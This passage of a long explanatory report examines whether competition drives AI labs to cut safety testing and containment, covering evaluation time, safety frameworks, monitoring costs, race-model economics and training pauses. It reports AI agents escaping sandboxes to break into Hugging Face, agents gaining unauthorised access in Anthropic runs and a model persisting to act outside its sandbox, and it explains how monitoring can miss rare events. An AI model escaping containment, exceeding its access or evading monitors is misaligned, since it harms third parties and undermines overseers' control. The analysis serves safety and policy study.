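Two current Anthropic employees supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks's remark supports Fortune's argument better than Chiodo's does, because it comes from a current employee. But he was explaining why companies build powerful models, which doesn't show how long they test them.

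NPR, the US public radio network, covered the resignation on 9 September. Jingnan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, described the fear that companies will use AI to improve AI so quickly that safety work cannot keep up, but added that this has not happened yet. The only former lab employee heard in the broadcast is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who explained how people could permanently lose control of AI. Researchers also told NPR that OpenAI was not prepared to control more capable agents, and that they doubted Anthropic was either. They were criticising safety work for falling behind, but nobody in the broadcast described a test that a lab had cut short.

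Earlier departures are similar. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, so was probably in a better position than Coxon to see safeguards under pressure. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Sharma on how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, was blunter on leaving in 2024. According to Windows Central, Leike disagreed with the company's leaders over safety strategy and said safety had taken a back seat to products.

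Worry about the pace of AI development is widespread. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a July petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development. Nolan puts the number above 1,300, perhaps because more people signed later. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that some of the labs' leaders also want outside restraint. However, a person could sign such a petition and still believe that their own employer tests its models properly.

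A smaller group has complained first-hand about testing time, including the people who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 and, in the Astra card, Apollo and AISI. Their complaints should count for more on this question than the resignations, which got more attention.

### Can a lab relax its rules if a rival does?

Each of these labs has a safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. All three have made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do, though in different ways.

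OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times report. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. METR was still judging GPT-5.6 Sol against this version in June 2026.

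Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a similar provision, because the company reasoned that it would add little to a danger a rival had already created. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

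The argument has some force, because withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people if it is already on sale elsewhere. But each lab is also a rival to the others, so a clause like this could let all of them loosen their rules in turn, each citing the lab that did so before it.

The clauses are good evidence that labs see competition as a legitimate reason to accept weaker protection, but poor evidence about testing time, because they mostly concern safeguards and don't specify how many days an evaluator should get. OpenAI does not appear to have relied on its clause for Astra. It placed the model in its highest risk category for cybersecurity and described the safeguards as its strongest yet.

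### The answer for each lab

At least two external evaluators had too little time with OpenAI's Astra to finish or fully interpret their work. The 2025 sources suggest that this was part of a longer decline in testing time, but OpenAI's automated testing has grown so much that the total amount of testing may well have increased. The evidence that competition is the cause is also only suggestive. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the Financial Times presented Astra's launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic, which would give OpenAI a motive to hurry. However, OpenAI had already delayed Astra once, and later in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

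It is not known whether Anthropic has shortened its safety testing. Its employees have been unusually frank about the AI race, and Marks explicitly cites commercial pressure, but none of them has described an evaluation being shortened to meet a launch date. Anthropic also releases fewer models than OpenAI by Tech Brew's count, which might leave more time to test each one.

Google DeepMind is even harder to judge because none of the evaluators' reports or staff accounts discussed here concerns testing at Google. Knowing when each outside tester received a model and when Google stopped changing it would be a good start.

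## What does it cost to secure AI agents during training and testing?

Labs have to pay for containment as well as testing. In August 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that stricter security in its research systems had taken substantial engineering work and incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not say how much it had spent.

The closest published figure for security spending is a joint one. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the industry body has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in nearly three years. Split equally among its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), that is roughly $600,000 per company per year. METR used AI processing worth about two-thirds of that amount in six days while investigating one incident. But the forum's money pays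 for shared research, and each lab's own security payroll is separate. No lab appears to have itemised its own security spending in its accounts of the incidents, or said how many people work on containing agents, though financial filings may show more.

### Closed networks

A closed network keeps an agent away from outside systems whatever the agent is trying to do, even when nobody is monitoring it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of control deterministic, because a rule that blocks outgoing traffic works the same way every time. A classifier, a model that sorts activity into harmless and suspicious, is probabilistic and will get some cases wrong.

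Blocking internet traffic costs very little. Most of the expense comes from replacing what the agents used the internet for. On 23 October OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The models still needed practice on websites, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI noted, so OpenAI collected a large amount of web content in advance, indexed it and stored copies for the models to search and browse. Somebody has to keep those copies up to date, and a stored page cannot take an order or reject a password unless engineers build a working imitation of the site.

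The lab also has to check that its security works. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own security boundaries, which takes a lot of computing power that could have gone into training or serving customers. OpenAI has a particular reason to run these tests, because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

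Some of the security groundwork predates the incidents. In 2024, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* called the protection of its research systems a "unique security challenge". One of its main concerns was the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Defences against theft cover only part of what it takes to contain an agent, because an agent starts inside the network rather than outside it, as a thief does.

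### Limited credentials

A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or a digital key. Security engineers try to give each user or program only the access its task requires, which limits the damage if another safeguard fails. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) applies this principle to the AI Security Institute's incident, in which the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise.

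The Frontier Model Forum discusses a rule of thumb that attacks hidden in the material an agent reads become much more dangerous when the agent can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out. An email assistant normally does all three, so a stranger's email could trick it into forwarding the owner's correspondence. Letting the assistant write only to approved recipients mostly prevents this, but also makes the assistant less useful.

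Limiting credentials therefore makes agents less useful and takes staff time. A lab could grant each permission when a task needs it and withdraw it straight afterwards. The forum considers this promising but says it works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox. A lab that trains agents on thousands of different tasks would have to work out the right permissions for each one, or write software to do so.

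This measure is also limited to credentials that the lab itself issues, and more spending would not change that. The agents that entered Hugging Face used credentials that Hugging Face's own users had left exposed online.

### Automated monitoring

Monitoring lets developers respond to a break-in sooner. OpenAI apparently learned of the Hugging Face break-in about a week late, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. An alarm in the first hour would have left the agents far less time to copy data.

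Using a large model to study everything an agent does would be expensive, so OpenAI now monitors in stages. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power.

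A simple formula gives a rough idea of the price. Let *s* be the share of an agent's output that a monitor reads, and let *r* be the cost of reading a piece of text divided by what it cost the agent to write it. The monitor then adds *s* × *r* to the cost of running the agent. As an illustration, with invented prices:

| Monitoring arrangement | Calculation | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything at a tenth of the agent's price | 1 × 0.1 | 10% |
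| Reads a fifth at a tenth of the price | 0.2 × 0.1 | 2% |
| Reads everything at a hundredth of the price, then rereads 2% at full price | (1 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 1) | 3% |

Reading a fifth of the output is the cheapest option, but it could miss a rare event entirely. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs. A monitor that read a random fifth of those runs would have had about a 26% chance of missing all six (0.8 to the sixth power). The two-stage arrangement checks every run for one percentage point more, though its cheap first stage will miss things that a better monitor would catch.

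The ratio between the price of reading an agent's output and the price of writing it may not stay low. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and wants its safeguards to become more capable along with the agents. If only a model as strong as the agent can detect what the agent is doing, that ratio will rise.

Incomplete monitoring has been a problem. Rein and Kaufman (2026) found in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when their test for METR began on 21 July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* reports that by October the company was monitoring every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology relays a somewhat different account from OpenAI, in which the earlier monitoring focused on frontier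 reinforcement learning runs, among other things, but did not cover every workload. The two accounts may describe different systems, since the METR test concerned one particular system.

Checking a monitoring system also takes skilled labour. David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research spent three weeks on one such check. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. Their internal report was 61 pages long.

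### Human review

A person has to decide whether an alarm is real. Suppose software flags 1% of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking those 1,410 runs would take about 350 hours, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work for one person, which any frontier lab could afford.

At 15 minutes each, people would need 2.3 million hours, or more than 1,100 working years, to read the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of Anthropic's later scan flagged. Transcripts from agents that have worked for days would probably take longer than 15 minutes each. Anthropic needed a second automated stage because hiring enough people to read them all would have been impractical.

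Responding to alerts quickly adds staffing costs. OpenAI now halts a flagged process if its safety and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A week has 168 hours, so keeping even one qualified person available at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays or illness. Once someone gives the order, research systems stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

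The value of this spending depends on how carefully people review what the agents do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may approve requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight, and that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. OpenAI's responders looked at the agents' message board in June but let the run continue. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

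### Slower experiments

All of these measures slow research down, and some consist almost entirely of extra work before research can continue. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. Even a modest version takes researchers away from experiments, and a run may have to wait while they write it. The benefit is that developers have to explain why a run is safe before it goes ahead, so they can find out beforehand if they are unable to.

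eWeek calls slower training and the other burdens of OpenAI's new controls a hidden "operational tax". The largest single payment so far may have been the pause after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that some training had stopped for a fortnight and that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August.

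The cost of delay is hard to estimate. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so at least some of the hardware stayed in use, and the delay cost less than two weeks' rent on all of OpenAI's hardware. But when a lab uses its own models to speed up its research, switching one off also slows that research. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon on an earlier case, when the company took down a popular internal system for more testing "at expense to internal acceleration". Roon thought this boded well for safety. thezvi agreed, but thought it was bad news that such a step should count as good news.

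### The case that the missing measures were cheap

Many security specialists have little patience with talk of great cost. On 13 October the trade publication CSO Online published interviews with about half a dozen of them, who thought the labs had failed to use containment practices that have been in textbooks since the 1990s. Hermes (2026), in *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue*, relays what they told the publication. (Hermes is an AI that writes a blog, so the quotations here are second-hand.)

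Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, attributed the Hugging Face attack to a hole in the sandbox rather than to very clever agents, saying the containment "was not configured correctly". Dan Wallach of RAND, a research institute, said the break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed". Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, said of the labs, "They are not as good as they think they are". OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CSO Online.

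Wallach's complaint is fair to OpenAI but not to Hugging Face, which noticed the agents and shut them out. Wallach's counter-example is the French lab Mistral, which saw its Large 4 model trying to operate outside its test environment and cut it off. Mistral is much smaller than OpenAI, so if its account is right, catching an agent that does this does not always take an enormous budget, though Mistral's model may have been easier to catch.

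Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* collected similar opinions in August. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, called the incidents "preventable security mistakes". Robert Costello of Merlin Group accepted that every company makes errors, but expected frontier labs to lead in designing systems that allow for them. Both work for security companies, and Axios notes that the market for products that secure AI sandboxes is growing. They may be right, but they have a commercial interest in saying that the problem is solvable.

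In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani of the security firm Horizon3.ai said that the company had seen comparable breakouts in 2019. Its co-founder was running a prototype agent on a home network when the agent logged in to a sound card's control page with the default password, got past a badly configured firewall and began scanning other systems. Antani and Evan Peña of the startup Armadin recommend treating an agent like an employee who might turn against the company, by limiting its permissions and logging everything it does. These measures are inexpensive, but the 2019 incident suggests that they are easier to know about than to apply without error, since a security specialist made the same kind of configuration mistake as the labs.

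Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, supports the charge of neglect with more specific evidence. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) points out that OpenAI failed to act on an early warning and later rebuilt a machine without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. Neither lapse had much to do with the cost of a fix. An engineer can install a published fix in an afternoon, though installing it across a large research system without interrupting anything takes longer.

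Green also notes that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws that had no fix. That part of the attack fits Lee's description less well. But OpenAI had chosen to let agents in a hacking test use a shared service with a route to the internet, and an engineer could have questioned that choice without knowing of any particular flaw.

### What isolation costs in progress

The labs' best reply is that agents need wide access to do useful research. A bank can lock down a payments system because it knows in advance what the system should do. An agent working on an open research question may need software, data or a tool that nobody listed beforehand, and waiting for approval of each request slows the work.

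One of OpenAI's cases shows how hard it can be to separate useful behaviour from dangerous behaviour. In July, OpenAI described testing an unreleased model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model came up with PowerCool, a new schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training. The model could keep working at a goal for a long time, and that persistence also led it to look for ways to act outside its sandbox. Earlier models had stopped when they met such a barrier and returned to the user. The sandbox that had been good enough for them no longer was, so OpenAI had to spend more to get the same protection.

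This reply is stronger for some kinds of work than others. An agent learning to use websites loses something when it trains on stored copies. An agent taking a hacking test has much less need of the live internet if its target is inside the sandbox. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test, where isolation would have disrupted OpenAI's work least, although the agents still needed to get software packages from somewhere.

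OpenAI's move to offline training in October weakens the reply further, because it shows that a lab can train frontier models without a live connection, though not how much slower or worse that training is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats sandboxes as the main safeguard during research and relies on close monitoring once staff start using a model. So the company evidently thinks isolation is worth its drawbacks at the stage when it knows least about a model.

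### The divide between security and safety staff

An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Joe complained in late September of a divide between cybersecurity and AI safety staff, according to Forlini. Joe wrote that safety researchers understand how models work and how they deceive the people evaluating them. Cybersecurity professionals, Joe wrote, have spent years, often decades, learning to think like attackers, but have "very little understanding" of how large training runs work or how groups of agents behave. Joe feared the divide would "cause great harm to the world".

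Joe described the previous three months as "hell" and had missed a sister's wedding while helping clean up after the incidents. Some readers objected that Joe was asking for sympathy while building the technology responsible. Forlini expected some security professionals to resent the suggestion that they don't understand AI. The specialists in CSO Online blame only the labs. As Hermes summarises their view, the labs treat cybersecurity as a branch of AI safety, assume they know more about it than anyone else, and reject advice from people who have built sandboxes for decades. Joe faults security professionals as well as the labs, but agrees with the specialists that knowledge is not reaching the people who need it.

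Lee (2026) complained in *Secure What Is Already Here* that a September Senate briefing on AI dangers included prominent AI researchers but nobody from cybersecurity or incident response.

Part of the trouble may be that AI safety and security define success differently. *AI safety vs security*, an essay by the software developer Alderson, contrasts safety methods, which work most of the time, with security fixes, which have to work every time. A safeguard that works in 99.9% of runs sounds excellent to someone trying to make a chatbot behave better. But over 141,006 runs it would fail about 141 times, and a security engineer would assume that one of those failures will cause serious harm.

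A bigger budget could pay for more specialists of both kinds without getting them to work together. OpenAI already had people to receive and assess the alert in June, but the agents kept their message board. The 30-minute rule partly addresses this, because it stops a run by default unless safety and research staff show that the alarm is false. The message board was real, so under that rule the run should have ended in June.

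## Why might a lab spend less on safety than it thinks wise?

Poor cooperation between specialists explains some of the missing safeguards. But a lab may also choose not to pay for a safeguard it understands and thinks worth having, if other people would bear most of the harm from an incident or if a rival could get ahead while the lab added it.

### Harm to outsiders

Suppose a lab has finished a model and could test it for one more month. The month would cost the lab 10 in expected profit and cut the chance of an incident from 10% to 2%. An incident would cost the lab 50 and outsiders 300. (These numbers are only an illustration; the unit could be millions of dollars.)

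| | Lab | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if an incident happens | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Expected loss without the test (10%) | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Expected loss with the test (2%) | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Expected saving from the test | 4 | 24 | 28 |

The lab skips the test because it would pay 10 to save only 4, though everyone together would save 28. Since the test lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, the lab would run it only if it bore more than 10 ÷ 0.08 = 125 of the 350, a little over a third. This can happen even if nobody at the lab is careless or thinks the test is useless. A manager who wanted to protect outsiders would have to argue for giving up profit.

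Economists call a cost like the 300 a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. Hugging Face was in the pedestrians' position in July 2026, when its staff had to clean up after a test that another company chose to run.

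The result depends on how well the test works. If the extra month of testing cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, it would save everyone combined 3.5, and skipping it would be sensible rather than selfish.

As Askell and colleagues point out, a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may also give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack minimal, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

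### What a rival adds

The lab's 10 need not all be a loss to the world. Suppose 2 of it pays for the testing, and the other 8 is profit from customers who sign up with a rival in the meantime. The rival gains that 8, and has the same choice to make about its own model. Counting testing costs, sales won or lost and its own expected loss from incidents, one lab would end up with:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
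|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | −3 | −11 |
| Lab skips the test | +3 | −5 |

Each lab is 6 better off if it skips the test, whatever its rival does. So both labs skip it and get −5 each, though they would have got −3 each if both had tested. A lab with no rival would run the test, because it would spend 2 to save 4.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as central to the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). The paper disputes that case, arguing that the gains from racing may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the +3 in the table overstates the gain, because a lab that skips a test this month will probably face a rival that skips the next one.

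Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, make a weaker assumption, that each company cuts back because of what it expects the others to do. That leaves more room for an agreement. They think cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, share large gains from cooperating and large losses if nobody does, and have little to gain by cheating and little to lose if another company cheats. The labs in the table have a lot to lose if another lab cheats, since a lab that tests alone falls from −3 to −11.

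*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a similar position. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate pay, but they also raised the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The study attributes unsafe choices partly to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not only to a taste for risk. Participants bore the risk themselves, so the effect did not depend on outsiders bearing it. People playing a game for small stakes may behave differently from a company with lawyers and a board.

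### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far such a race could push safety down. They had in mind a race to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Their assumptions are simple:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
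- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions always slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would gain by changing alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

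*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and the highest enmity, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80%. A larger *μ* makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping.

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it needs them to win. When every team knows every other's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses precautions equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader with a comfortable margin can afford to be careful, while one with a rival just behind it can't. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

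| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because having more teams then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. At *μ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

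Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for a real lab, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the last column resembles the position of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both publish their models' scores. According to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*, Amodei has also said that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model, a lead that small leaves little room for caution.

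A lab can have enmity toward a rival without disliking it. If the lab believes it is the most responsible, it has a principled reason to mind a rival winning, which has exactly the same effect in the formula as greed. Amodei writes that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. He may be right, but a lab that believes this has more reason to take risks to stay ahead.

The model leaves out much of what happened in 2026. It covers a single race with one winner, whereas labs release new AI models every few weeks and live with the consequences of the previous release. Askell and colleagues also consider a perpetual race, and think it still rewards speed if the companies are close together. They acknowledge that the first company into a market does not always do best, because later companies can learn from its mistakes.

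The model also has no customers, courts or regulators. Its disasters are equally bad for every team, so it does not cover harm to outsiders.

Precautions also may not always slow a lab down. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that progress on safety has mostly been intertwined with progress in general. One of his examples is training on human feedback, which helped turn language models into usable assistants. His point is a good one for some research, but a month's wait or a closed network does slow a lab down.

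### When safety pays

Companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues say these reasons are strong enough when the company and its customers know how safe the product is, the customers prefer safer products, and the company cares about its future dealings with them. An unsafe product then loses the company sales and damages its reputation, and may bring lawsuits or burdensome regulation. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible explanation of why drug companies, which also profit from being early to market, do not race to the bottom on safety.

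They expected these incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how risky a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A customer whose own work goes smoothly has little selfish reason to leave a lab whose model attacked a stranger.

Still, customers, investors and regulators may punish a lab more heavily than in the illustration. If they raised the lab's own loss from 50 to above 125, it would run the test without any new law. OpenAI's losses after July 2026 included a two-week pause in some training as well as its security work. A lab that had estimated its loss from an incident at 50 might well revise that figure after seeing OpenAI's losses.

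A government can also penalise a lab heavily and very quickly. In June, the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most advanced models over a safety concern, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic replied that rival systems, including OpenAI's, could also do what had prompted the concern. If Anthropic was right, the government penalised one lab for a problem its competitors shared, which harms the lab but gives it little reason to be more careful than they are.

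The evidence from investors is thin. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, after Amodei announced voluntary limits on the company's own work. Investors evidently didn't see the limits as a disaster, but one morning's trading in a newly listed company doesn't prove much. They had also bought the shares at $83 earlier that month, when Anthropic's break-ins were already public.

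Recruitment may be a better incentive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when new staff chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic is racing on capability as well as safety, which pushes its rivals to do both, even though Amodei accepts that a lab can influence others on safety without leading.

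### What the labs say about slowing down

Leaders at both companies describe their situation in much the same terms as the race model. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its successors, because the company sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not think researchers should collectively accelerate such work greatly.

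This is the background to his warning about scaling at maximum speed, which OpenAI later repeated. He promises that OpenAI will hold back on its own when necessary, but wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards for continued development. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer also called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

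Anthropic's position is similar. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reports the company's view that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. In a passage that Lockwood quotes from another of his essays, Amodei calls legislation the only solution to the pressure of the commercial race. In September he proposed a slowdown in three steps:

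1. Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. But agreements between competitors can conflict with antitrust law, which exists partly to stop rivals from making deals that hurt customers. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

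In his second essay, in November, Dario Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much caution a lab gives up when it acts alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if control is lost after six more generations of models, 14-day waits would delay the loss by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do, so if he is right about the danger, the race explains Anthropic's choice without excusing it.

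Sceptics suspect that the labs ask for rules because the rules would benefit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of the proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf argues that the company was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it wants the government to require testing it already does. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and an evaluator earning a fifth of that while working among its staff would eventually apply for one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that Pachocki's essay came out three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra.

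These statements are hard to judge because a sincere lab caught in a race and a cynical lab in the lead would both ask for rules that bind everyone. A lab's support for a policy is more informative when the policy could cost it a lot of money. Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability law and says that complying with AI regulation should not shield a company from lawsuits. Since Anthropic has break-ins of its own to answer for, his position is at least mild evidence against the cynical reading.

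### How new laws would change the sums

Two proposals in the US Congress would change a lab's incentives to spend on safety. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described both in December 2026, when neither was law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

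In the illustration, the lab runs the test only if it expects to pay more than 75, a quarter of the outsiders' 300. But victims can only sue if they know what happened, and some of those in Anthropic's cases had not noticed the break-ins. If only one victim in five found out and won full compensation, the lab would expect to pay outsiders 60 and would still skip the test. Liability therefore works much better when labs must also disclose incidents.

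The lab's incentive also depends on whether a victim has to prove carelessness. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. If a court regarded skipping the test as careless, skipping would cost the lab 35 on average and testing would cost 11, so the lab would have a strong incentive to test. But if every lab skips the test, a court might decide that skipping it is normal.

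Competition can lead a lab to skip testing even when it is liable for all the damage it causes. Suppose competition intensifies and the month's delay now costs the lab 30, of which 28 is business lost to the rival. A lab that had to pay for all 350 of the damage would save only 28 by testing, so it would still skip the test. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but says it is not enough on its own, and this is one way it could fail.

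An approval rule does not depend on the lab's estimate of its losses. If the regulator requires the test, a lab that skips it cannot release the model. Its rival has to wait too, so customers don't switch, and both labs move from −5 to −3. A lab could therefore sincerely want such a rule and also benefit from it. Amodei had called in June for the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

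The regulator would need to know which models are dangerous, and Askell and colleagues warn that a regulator without good information may be too strict or too lenient. A more immediate problem is that a rule that applied only at release would not have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Amodei's November proposal, as Parekh summarises it, would let the government or licensed testers block internal training too.

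## What happened when labs delayed releases and paused training?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, delayed one model and shelved another. Anthropic also paused some of its training. Both labs did this even though, in the race model, a lab with a rival just behind it can take few precautions.

### The first pause

Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code. Its engineers then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

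OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Parekh dates this pause to late July, but OpenAI did not announce it until 18 August, so the pauses are easy to miscount. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that day that the company "would pause" some training, although OpenAI had described the two-week pause in the past tense.

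The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), so if the hold began in late July, it lasted about a month. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued throughout, so customers may not have noticed the pause.

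### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

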